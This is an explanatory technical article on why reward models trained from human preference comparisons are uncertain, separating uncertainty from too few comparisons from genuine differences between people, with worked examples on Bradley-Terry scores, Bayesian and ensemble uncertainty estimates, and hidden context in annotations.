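# Uncertainty in Human Preference Data from Too Little Data and from Genuine Diversity

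## Preference data and how reward models learn from it

Human preference data records which of two answers to the same prompt people preferred. Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT on this data because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes an answer good, but most people can read two answers and pick one. A preference history is a set of these comparisons from one or more people. It can leave a model unsure of what people want, either because it contains too few comparisons or because people want different things.

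Ten people read a prompt in which someone asks whether to leave a steady job and open a bakery. Answer A lists the risks in three blunt sentences. Answer B is longer and kinder, and leaves the decision more open. Six people prefer A and four prefer B. A developer who wants to train a model on this result has to decide how to interpret the split.

Perhaps ten people are too few. If another thousand voted, 80% of them might favour A, or a slight majority might favour B, and the developer will not know until they vote. This is data scarcity, which means there are too few comparisons, or none of the kind needed, to determine what a person or group prefers.

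The ten people may instead want different things. Some may like blunt advice and others gentle advice, and each would choose the same way next week. A thousand more votes might then split 600 to 400, which would give the developer a good estimate of each group's size but not an answer that suits both groups. These stable differences between people in what they want from the same prompt are preference diversity. Preference diversity and too little data can also occur together, since ten votes are a poor guide to the size of any group.

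### What one row of a preference dataset holds

A row of preference data usually holds a prompt, the answer a person preferred, and the answer they rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of exchanges that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. A participant asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer.

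The participant presumably preferred the chosen answer because it is right, but it is also longer and more cautious, and the row doesn't record which of these decided the choice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that curated preference data on a large scale, describes this missing information as a fundamental flaw of today's preference data. A preferred answer also isn't necessarily correct. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the statisticians' survey, that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

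Preference data usually loses the strength of a preference as well. Lambert describes five- and eight-step scales on which annotators mark how much better one answer is, but notes that developers still reduce these ratings to binary labels before training, so strong and slight preferences get the same label. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the paper that brought the method to deep learning, gave people two options besides choosing the better of two clips of a simulated agent's behaviour. They could call the clips equally good, which the researchers recorded as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the database.

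Leaving out repeated labels of the same pair does the most damage in the bakery case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and, to save money, collected only one label for most comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If opinion were split in the same proportion on every pair, that rate would correspond to roughly 84 people in 100 on one side and 16 on the other, so a second label would often have differed from the first. With one label per pair, the developer in the bakery case would see a single vote for A or B and would not see how opinion was split.

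According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), the major public datasets carry either one annotator's label or a single consensus label. Under majority voting, a six-to-four vote and a ten-to-zero vote produce the same label. An average hides less of the disagreement, but still a good deal. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset at first gave only the mean of several annotators' scores, and a later release added the individual scores.

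Many annotators do not help much if each of them sees different pairs. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required data in which at least two independent judges had assessed the same answers, which ruled out many open datasets because every annotator had rated a separate set. A column that identifies the annotator would also let the developer check whether the four people who chose the gentle answer about the bakery chose gentle answers elsewhere. Without that column, the annotator's identity is part of the hidden context, meaning anything that influences a judgement but never reaches the reward model.

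Some datasets keep fuller records. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, each annotated by two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. It also records the strength of each preference and separate verdicts on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested a training method on MultiPref using only one of the four annotations for each comparison, chosen at random, to imitate the data normally used in RLHF. It is harder to know what data AI companies hold privately. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

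### The three steps of RLHF

RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The InstructGPT recipe is still the standard way to explain it.

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train a language model to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts here.
2. The model produces several answers to each of a further set of prompts (about 33,000), and contractors rank them. On these rankings developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt with an answer and returns a score, so that the answers people preferred score higher.
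3. The language model answers more prompts (about 31,000), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model of step 1.

Step 3 needs no human labels. The language model therefore can't learn what the reward model failed to learn from the preference history unless developers collect more comparisons, which they can do as often as they can afford.

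Because of the ranking in step 2, a preference history can have far more rows than separate judgements. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each stored as a row, all from one person at one sitting. When the researchers shuffled such rows into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together instead.

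RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use rewards that a program can check. Lambert describes what remains for preference training as largely style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. These are also the things people can disagree about most.

### From choices to scores

A reward model has to turn choices into numbers, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. The model assumes that

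$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(A)-r(B)))}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and InstructGPT's developers set it so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

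Inverting the formula gives the gap for any preference rate as the natural logarithm of the odds. For the bakery prompt, the rate is 60%, so the odds are 0.6 to 0.4 and the gap is log(1.5), or about 0.41.

Training reaches that number through a loss, a quantity that the developers' software tries to make as small as possible. For each row the loss is

$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen answer preferred to rejected answer})$$

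This is the cross-entropy loss, and it is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the choice the person made. In training, each row pushes the gap towards the choice it records, with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the other choice. Suppose the gap is 0.41, which gives A a probability of about 0.6. Each of the six votes for A pushes the gap up with a force of 0.4, and each of the four votes for B pushes it down with a force of 0.6. Both sides total 2.4, so the gap doesn't change.

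With a single vote for A and none for B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so training on that comparison alone would push the gap towards infinity. Developers limit this by stopping training early (most commonly after one pass over the data, according to Lambert) or by penalising large parameters.

Other rows also limit it. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, and it uses the same parameters to score every answer to every prompt rather than storing a separate score for each answer. Votes about blunt and gentle answers elsewhere in the preference history therefore change the scores for the bakery prompt too. The shared parameters also let the reward model score answers that nobody has compared.

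Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest gap between two answers' scores into a strong tendency to give the higher-scoring one. Liu and colleagues give the formula for the language model that best balances high scores against the drift penalty. Under this formula, training multiplies the original odds of answering with A instead of B by exp(gap/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty. A 60% preference for A corresponds to a gap of 0.41, which raises the odds by half at τ = 1 and about 58-fold at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, a model that used to give the two answers equally often would give A about 98% of the time.

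### One score for everybody, and no margin of error

The score in the formula depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on who is choosing. In statistical terms, as Liu and colleagues put it, the formula assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. If the six and the four have settled and opposite tastes, the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this. It treats all ten as interchangeable people who each lean slightly towards A, and it treats the four votes for B as chance. Some votes do vary by chance, through slips, inattention and near-indifference, which make one person's answers vary even when their preferences don't. This variation is called label noise, and the formula treats every minority vote as an instance of it, whatever the cause.

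Ouyang and colleagues found some evidence that a shared score is a fair approximation. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy, only slightly below the 72.4% for labelers they had trained on. However, OpenAI had chosen these labelers with a screening test, and one criterion was how well they agreed with the company's researchers. Labelers selected this way probably disagree less than the public at large, so the result is weak evidence that a shared score would suit the public.

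The other limitation is that the reward model returns a single number for each answer, with no indication of how much data lies behind it. Six votes out of ten give a gap of 0.41, and so do 600 out of 1,000. Statisticians have long known how to put margins of error on Bradley-Terry scores for a fixed list of competitors, such as chess players. In RLHF, however, the competitors are new answers to new prompts, and the people who judge them differ from one another. Liu and colleagues say that finding methods that stay valid under these conditions is largely an open problem.

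Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It has the same two limitations because it starts from the same Bradley-Terry formula and the same single score.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statistics and machine learning distinguish uncertainty due to limited knowledge from uncertainty due to real variation. The first kind, called epistemic uncertainty, can be reduced with more or better data. For example, someone who has tossed an unfamiliar coin four times cannot tell whether it is biased, but a thousand more tosses would largely settle the question.

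Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in labels that remains when the model's inputs are fixed, however much more data of the same kind a developer collects. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a fair coin, whose next toss nobody can predict with more than 50% confidence, however many tosses they have seen.

By these definitions, uncertainty from scarce data is epistemic. Uncertainty from diverse preferences is aleatoric for a reward model that is given only the prompt and the answers, because more votes of the same kind would not remove the disagreement. Some of that variation could become predictable if the model's input also identified who was choosing. Similarly, someone who knew the coin's full physical state could arguably predict the toss better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025)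 concludes from this that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is clear only within a given model of the situation.

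## Uncertainty from too few comparisons

Whether data is scarce depends on the question. Ten thousand comparisons of chat replies may show clearly that people like short replies but nothing about how formal they want a legal letter to be. There are too few comparisons to settle a question if they are consistent with several answers that differ enough to matter, and if more comparisons could rule some of those answers out. The second condition excludes uncertainty that comes from people disagreeing, since more comparisons would measure the disagreement without removing it.

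Developers can have too few labels per pair, too few pairs, or no pairs of the kind that the trained system will later produce.

Pairs usually get few labels each. OpenAI paid for only one label on most of InstructGPT's comparisons. If every split of opinion was equally likely beforehand and one person chooses A, there is still a one-in-four chance that most people prefer B. A second label on the same pair would help, but it costs as much as labeling a new pair.

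Having few comparison pairs limits what a reward model can learn about prompts and responses outside those pairs. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, put the usual number at hundreds of thousands, far less data than language models learn from. Those pairs have to represent every topic and style that users might ask for.

The missing kinds of pair are harder to notice. Reinforcement learning changes the answers a model gives, so the reward model scores answers unlike any that people compared. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log and cannot try actions itself. They name two basic problems, limited coverage and a mismatch between the logged data and the behaviour the agent is supposed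 to learn. A reward model that developers fit once and then use throughout reinforcement learning has much the same problems.

Any of these shortages can also affect one person or a small group inside a preference history that is large overall.

### The margin shrinks and the split stays

Suppose five people compare the two bakery answers and three choose A. Let p be the share of the whole population that would choose A, and assume that before the vote every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely (a uniform prior). After a votes for A and b votes for B, Bayes' rule gives a beta distribution for p, with

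$$\text{mean } m=\frac{a+1}{a+b+2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{a+b+3}}$$

If three of five votes favor A, the mean is 0.57 and the standard deviation is 0.175. There is a 95% probability that p lies between about 0.22 and 0.88, and roughly one chance in three that most people prefer B. If 600 of 1,000 votes favor A, the mean is 0.60, the standard deviation is 0.015, and the 95% range narrows to between 0.57 and 0.63. The width of the range is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about four times as many votes.

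The split itself barely changes. Someone who has seen all thousand votes should guess that the next person will choose A, and will be wrong about 40% of the time.

Five votes put A's Bradley-Terry score minus B's between −1.2 and 2.0, while a thousand put it between 0.28 and 0.53. With the weak drift penalty from the earlier example (τ = 0.1), a model that began with no leaning would end up almost always answering with B if the difference were −1.2, and almost always with A if it were 2.0. Five votes are too few for the developer to know which of these two opposite models to train.

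The calculation assumes that the voters are a random sample of the people the developer cares about. A thousand votes from an unrepresentative group give an equally narrow margin of error around the wrong number.

### Coverage matters more than volume

Most answers that a reward model scores have no votes at all, so developers need a way to carry a margin of error over from the pairs people did compare. The Bayesian linear reward model is the easiest method to follow by hand. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers z, called an embedding, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, θᵀz. Before training, each weight in θ has a normal distribution around zero with precision λ (precision is one divided by the variance). Comparisons then add precision, which accumulates in a matrix H:

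$$H=\lambda I+\sum_i w_i\,d_i d_i^{\top}, \qquad w_i=p_i(1-p_i)$$

Here d is the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers, and p is the probability that the model gives to the choice. The uncertainty of a score is

$$u=\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z}$$

For the gap between two answers, the formula uses the difference between their embeddings instead of z. The formula comes from a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution at the peak of the posterior.

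Each comparison adds precision only in the direction in which its two answers differ. For example, an embedding might have just two numbers, length and formality, with λ equal to 1 and every comparison close to a toss-up, so that w is about 0.25. After a hundred comparisons whose answers differ by one unit in length and not in formality, the length weight has a precision of about 100 × 0.25 + 1 = 26 and a standard deviation of 1/√26 ≈ 0.20. The formality weight still has the standard deviation of 1.0 that it had before training.

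| Comparisons collected | Standard deviation, length weight | Standard deviation, formality weight | Standard deviation of the gap when one answer is a unit longer and a unit more formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on length | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 on length | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 on length, 50 on formality | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

For a pair that differs in both respects, a hundred well-spread comparisons are worth far more than ten thousand about length alone.

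Real answers rarely differ in only one respect. The preferred answer about the South African president, for example, was both longer and more cautious than the other. If the longer answer is also the more formal one in all hundred comparisons, the developer learns the sum of the weights on length and formality quite well (standard deviation 0.20). But judging an answer that is longer and less formal requires the difference between the weights, and its standard deviation is still 1.41, as it was before anyone voted.

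The factor w is largest when opinion is divided. It is 0.24 for a 60–40 split, 0.09 for 90–10 and about 0.01 for 99–1. Liu, Shi and Sun derive the same expression in the statisticians' survey and conclude that a comparison is most informative when the two answers being compared differ strongly and the outcome isn't nearly certain. Comparing a pair that divides people therefore lowers u more than comparing a pair on which they agree, so u can't measure disagreement.

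*RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, tested this method alongside others. It followed earlier work in leaving out w to save computation. With a fixed embedding, its u depends only on which answers people compared. Swapping the winner and loser in every row of the preference history would not change u.

People can't compare everything a model might say, and they may not need to. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, studied a system that generates several answers and picks the one whose score has the highest lower bound. They proved a limit on how far its choice falls short of the best candidate on average. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, and it depends on how well those comparisons cover the best answers rather than all possible answers. This is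 encouraging if people have compared good answers of the relevant kind, but it gives little protection if the best answers are of a kind that nobody has compared.

### How an ensemble estimates uncertainty

The most common method in practice is the reward model ensemble.

1. The developer makes several reward models with different random starting parameters. They can be complete models or small networks, called heads, that share one language model.
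2. Each member trains on the same preference history with the usual loss. Some developers give each member a different random resample of the rows.
3. Every member scores the new answer.
4. The average of these scores becomes the reward, and their standard deviation becomes u.

Suppose five ensemble members estimate the reward gap between the two bakery answers as 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. For two drafts of a legal letter, their estimates are −1.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. Both averages are 0.4, so a single reward model might well treat the two cases alike. The standard deviation, however, is 0.07 for the bakery and 0.90 for the letter. Training brought the members' estimates together where the preference data had many relevant comparisons, but elsewhere the estimates still depend more on each member's random initialization.

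Some of the spread in an ensemble's scores can be unrelated to preferences, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Two members can give the same score difference between any two responses and still give scores that differ by a constant. *RewardUQ* describes a penalty that keeps each member's scores centred on zero, and warns that developers often overlook this step.

Agreement between ensemble members can also mislead. In the earlier example of a hundred comparisons, the longer answer was always the more formal one. If a linear ensemble is trained on them by gradient descent, each comparison changes the length weight and the formality weight by the same amount, so the difference between the two weights stays at its starting value. If all the members start with both weights close to zero, each member's two weights will finish nearly equal. The members will then agree that an answer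 one unit longer and one unit less formal is neither better nor worse, although no comparison tested that trade-off. The Bayesian formula gives a standard deviation of 1.41 here, while the ensemble gives one close to zero.

In this example, the ensemble's spread depends on how widely the developer scattered the starting points. The ETH Zurich ensembles can therefore include a second penalty that keeps the heads different by pulling each one back towards its own random start. Large neural networks behave less neatly than a model with two weights, but they have the same problem wherever the data doesn't constrain a direction.

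Members also share the flaws in their data. If annotators regularly preferred a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, every member learns that preference, and adding members only makes the result look more certain. When the heads share one language model, two answers with almost the same embedding also get almost the same score from every head, even if one contains a serious error. A small spread is therefore only weak evidence that there is enough data, although a large spread is a fairly good reason to suspect scarcity.

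### Ten reward models trained alike

Banerjee and colleagues measured how much the scores of such members differ. They trained ten reward models on the same dataset with the same settings and used them to score answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. In one example, the ten scores varied widely even for a correct answer to the question of who created Superman.

For each test item, they calculated the variance of the ten scores for the preferred answer. They also calculated the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, because taking the difference removes any constant offset between the models. Scores ran from 1 to 20.

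| RewardBench category | Variance of the score difference, mean (median) | Variance of one score, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.37 (1.38) | 4.22 (3.81) |
| Safety | 1.56 (0.85) | 5.56 (5.14) |
| Chat, hard | 0.80 (0.24) | 4.95 (4.53) |
| Reasoning | 0.09 (0.01) | 4.71 (4.44) |

A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large on a 20-point scale. Most of this variance, however, comes from shifts that move both answers' scores together. If the models erred independently and equally on the two answers, the variance of the difference would be about twice that of a single score. Instead it is smaller in every category, and close to zero on reasoning. The difference is more useful to a developer who cares about preferences, because a shift common to both scores doesn't change which answer wins.

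The score differences vary widely between categories and between items. For hard chat questions, the mean difference is more than three times the median, so a minority of items accounts for much of the spread. A single margin of error for the whole reward model would be too wide for most of these items and too narrow for some.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute these variances partly to limited data and partly to randomness in training, such as learning from small batches over few passes. All ten models were trained on the same comparisons, so the variances do not include how much the scores would have changed if the developers had collected different ones. The near-perfect agreement on reasoning shows that the models are consistent with one another, but they could all still be wrong.

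### No method wins everywhere

The ETH Zurich researchers tested four ways of estimating uncertainty: the Bayesian linear model, an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters (small sets of extra parameters that adjust a whole language model), and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one trained model on each of 20 runs, which gives 20 slightly different scores.

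They trained on three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 dataset (273,000). They tested on RewardBench. The underlying language models were Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers also used versions with up to 8 billion parameters that Skywork had already trained as reward models on about 26 million pairs. They tested the adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required.

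Each method gave every answer a range, r ± βu, and the researchers called a prediction confident if the ranges of the two answers did not overlap. They ranked the methods with the score

$$RS=\frac{CT}{T+0.2F}-\frac{CF}{F+0.2T}$$

where T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the confident ones among them. Take a model that gets 80 pairs out of 100 right and is confident about 50 of those and 5 of its 20 errors. It scores 0.46. An equally accurate model that is confident about everything scores 0.40.

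The Bayesian linear model did best in most settings, but the 20-head ensemble beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian model and the 20 heads leave the underlying language model unchanged, and both improved considerably when it had already been trained as a reward model. With an ordinary Qwen model, the adapters and dropout did better because they also adjust the language model. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

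Most methods were reasonably well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the pairs to which it gives a 70% probability turn out as predicted. The average calibration error was typically below 0.10. For the upper and lower bounds, it was typically below 0.04, but it was much higher for the 20 heads on the ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The low error for the bounds is less impressive than it looks, because it counts only violations. A method that gave every pair a range from 0% to 100% would have no error, so they also counted confident correct predictions. The width of the ranges also depended partly on the researchers' choice of β, which was 2 for the 20 heads and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian model.

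UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model, which limits what the study can show about people. An AI labeller can be inconsistent, but its labels don't record how a population divides over an answer. The researchers also used this dataset to choose each method's settings. The results are better evidence about the amount of data and the design of the model than about uncertainty in human preferences. The study also did not include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether better estimates of u lead to better assistants.

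### Confidence intervals for reward scores

Ensembles and Bayesian heads give a width that the developer has to scale. A confidence interval comes with a promise. If researchers repeated the whole data collection many times, 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. Liu, Lu and Sun derived such intervals for reward models whose annotators differ in reliability. They multiply the gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a factor σ(x), which depends on facts about the annotator such as age, education and familiarity with language models:

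$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\sigma(x)(r(A)-r(B)))}$$

With a reward gap of 0.41, an annotator prefers A 50% of the time if their reliability factor σ is 0, 60% if it is 1, and 69% if it is 2. When σ is negative, the annotator tends to pick the worse answer. The method estimates the reward and σ together, and its intervals include the extra uncertainty from estimating both.

The "heterogeneous" feedback in the paper's title therefore refers only to differences in how reliable annotators are. The method still assumes one correct reward for everyone, so if older annotators wanted gentler advice than younger ones, it could represent this only as a difference in reliability.

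In simulations where the true reward was known, 95% intervals based on 200 comparisons contained it in 92% to 94% of cases, depending on the answer tested. With 600 comparisons, the intervals contained it in 95% of cases and were slightly more than half as long. These simulations had only three reward parameters to estimate.

The researchers then applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. For two film reviews written by different language models, the estimated scores were 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so picking the first review as the winner would have been little better than tossing a coin. For two answers to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe, the scores were 1.445 and −0.101, and the interval for the difference, from 0.384 to 2.708, excludes zero. The margin of error was about 1.16 in both cases, but only the lead between the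 recipes was larger than that. Over 805 prompts, with unclear cases counted as ties, one model had a win rate of 50.4% against the other.

There are two reasons to treat the PRISM intervals with caution. First, the theory behind them describes what happens as the number of comparisons grows while the number of weights stays fixed, but the embedding has 2,048 numbers, so there are roughly 16 training comparisons for each weight. Chen and colleagues criticise this type of theory in reinforcement learning generally because it can miss the statistical bottlenecks of large problems. Second, the theory assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, and the intervals do not account for error in that assumption.

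Another weakness probably makes the intervals too wide. Liu, Lu and Sun calculate the margin for the difference between two scores by adding their variances, reasoning that the answers came from different language models. But both scores came from the same estimated weights, so some of the error is likely to cancel, as it did among the ten models that Banerjee and colleagues trained.

### What unlimited comparisons would leave open

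Asking every possible comparison often enough would remove the uncertainty that comes from too little data, but some uncertainty about rewards would remain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines which reward functions a developer still couldn't tell apart after collecting unlimited data of a given type. When several remain possible, the reward is only partially identifiable.

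The arbitrary zero point of the scores is the simplest case. Another concerns rewards that an agent collects step by step. People who compare only complete sequences reveal something about the totals, but not how each total divides between the steps. Skalse and colleagues show that a developer can change the rewards by

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

without affecting any comparison of complete sequences. Here the agent takes action a and moves from state s to state s′, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Φ is any function of the state that has the same value at every starting point. Added up over a sequence, the Φ terms cancel except for the one at the start, so every total shifts by the same amount. In a chatbot's answer, votes on the whole text would similarly not show which sentence earned the score.

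Inconsistent choices can help show how much better one answer is than another. If people always chose the better answer, A over B and B over C, scores of 100, 2 and 1 would fit their choices as well as 3, 2 and 1. If they sometimes choose the worse answer, and do so more often when the two are close, we can estimate each gap from how often they choose the worse one. Skalse and colleagues found that comparisons with this kind of noise determine the reward more fully than perfectly consistent ones. The result depends heavily on the noise following the Bradley-Terry form, and on people judging each pair many times, which real preference histories almost never include.

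Whether the leftover ambiguity matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. In reinforcement learning, adding 100 to every score changes nothing, but doubling every score changes the result because it is equivalent to halving the drift penalty. The order of the answers alone therefore does not determine how strongly the trained model should favour the better one.

The problem is more serious when the trained system meets situations that could not occur in the setting where people made their comparisons. The data then does not constrain the rewards for those situations, and Skalse and colleagues point out that these rewards will mostly reflect the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. More comparisons from the old setting would not help, but comparisons from the new one could. If a developer can collect them, the problem is the same as having no pairs of the right kind.

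All these results also assume that people choose as the model describes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely do so exactly. If two groups firmly want opposite things, unlimited votes will give an exact gap that describes neither group.

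## Diversity in what people want

In the bakery case, some people may like blunt advice and others gentle advice. This difference is preference diversity if they read the prompt the same way, know the same relevant facts, and would still choose differently from each other every time someone asked them.

Votes also split because of label noise and indifference. An annotator who prefers A may click on B by accident. This is label noise, and asking again would usually correct it. An annotator may also be indifferent, for example when two answers differ only by a comma, and pick either one when forced to choose. These votes vary even though nobody has made a mistake, and a "no preference" button would record the indifference.

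Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a mole. An annotator who thinks the user means the animal prefers the answer about traps, and one who thinks the user means a skin mole prefers the answer that recommends a doctor. If the user had specified which kind of mole, the annotators might well have agreed. Annotators also disagree because their expertise differs. For example, a pharmacist might notice that the better-written of two answers gives a dangerous dose, while four other annotators miss it. Those four would probably change their votes if the pharmacist pointed it out.

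One person's preferences can also change over time. Someone new to baking wants a bread recipe that explains every step, and a year later wants only the quantities. Both votes were right when the person cast them, and recording the date of each would explain the difference.

### Which disagreement to remove

A developer should remove accidental clicks and votes from people who missed a serious error, because those votes don't reflect what anyone wants. Indifference is worth keeping as a tie, since it means either answer will do. In the mole case, deleting the minority's votes would train the model to guess, whereas keeping both readings could help it learn to ask which mole the user means. If a person's preferences change and the aim is to serve them now, their recent votes should count for more.

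Preference data should preserve differences in what people want. A developer may still decide to give everyone the same answer, but should know how many people that answer disappoints.

These rules are hard to apply because developers rarely know why a vote split. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA cleaned a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three differed by more than 2 points. They reasoned that such a disagreement meant the task was overly subjective or annotators had missed something important.

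The rule therefore removes both diversity and missed errors, and it can turn a close vote into a unanimous one. If five annotators give −2, −1, −1, 2 and 3, the rule keeps the three negative scores and records a slight preference for the first answer. The final label doesn't reflect the two people who preferred the second answer, one of them strongly. This may do little harm for a coding question with a right answer, but it would do a lot of harm in the bakery case.

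Instructions to annotators also affect what counts as a mistake. NVIDIA asked its annotators to check whether code had enough comments, so an annotator who chose code without comments because they preferred it would have broken the guidelines. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, deliberately gave participants no guidelines about what makes an answer good, so in their data the same choice would count as a preference.

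Researchers often treat a preference for long answers as a bias, because people may mistake length for quality, but this is disputed. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, found a large effect, with each extra 100 characters in a model's opening answer associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it. Some people do want more detail, though, and a developer who corrects for length overrules them along with the people who mistook length for quality.

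Developers sometimes have good reason to overrule even a sincere preference, for example when an annotator wants help with something dangerous. Overruling it is a policy decision, and a developer who deletes such votes as noise makes that decision without acknowledging it.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, put all these causes into one framework. They write the value of an answer as u(a, z). Here a is what the reward model receives, and z is the hidden context, which covers everything else that affects the judgement. For any given z, the annotator chooses the answer with the higher value, or picks at random if the values are equal. The probability of a vote for A is the average over all contexts, weighted by how common each one is:

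$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[O(A,B,z)\right],\qquad O(A,B,z)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } u(A,z)>u(B,z)\\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } u(A,z)=u(B,z)\\ 0 & \text{if } u(A,z)<u(B,z)\end{cases}$$

They describe four cases:

- Partial observability, where annotators know something that the reward model doesn't, such as the date.
- Several objectives, where a developer merges data that annotators judged by different standards. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both doesn't receive the standard as an input.
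- A diverse population, where z is the identity of the annotator.
- Irrational or noisy decisions, where z is a passing error in how someone values an answer.

HelpSteer3 may contain another example. Annotators from the contractor Scale AI mostly called one answer "better" than the other, while those from the contractor Translated gave many more near-ties. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators to judge more firmly, or that Translated's prompts were easier. If training is the reason, the hidden context includes which company hired the annotator.

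Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. In their example, 80% of users come from high-income families and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but the other 20% may never learn how they could afford college.

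The diverse population is only one of the four cases, and the formula can't distinguish it from the others. If 60% of people always prefer the blunt bakery answer (A) and 40% always prefer the gentle one, the formula gives A a probability of 0.6.

Now suppose that everyone has the same taste but judges unreliably. The true values of the answers are μ(A) and μ(B), and each judgement adds a fresh normal error with a standard deviation of 1 to each of them. Then

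$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(A)-\mu(B)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ(A) is 0.36 higher than μ(B), this probability is also 0.6. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to either set of votes would learn the same gap of 0.41.

If the developer asked everyone twice, nobody in the population with fixed tastes would change their answer, while 48% of the population with a fresh error each time would. Preference diversity therefore requires a z that stays with the person, but the average over z is the same whether or not z stays fixed. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a single score fitted to such votes ranks the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count.

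### How often annotators disagree

In the early RLHF papers, from 2020 to 2022, annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers on 63% to 77% of comparisons. The rate for InstructGPT's contractors was 73%. Random choices would give 50%.

An agreement rate shows little about why labelers disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. They would agree at that rate if they split 84–16 on every pair of responses, but also if they all agreed on 46% of the pairs and guessed on the rest.

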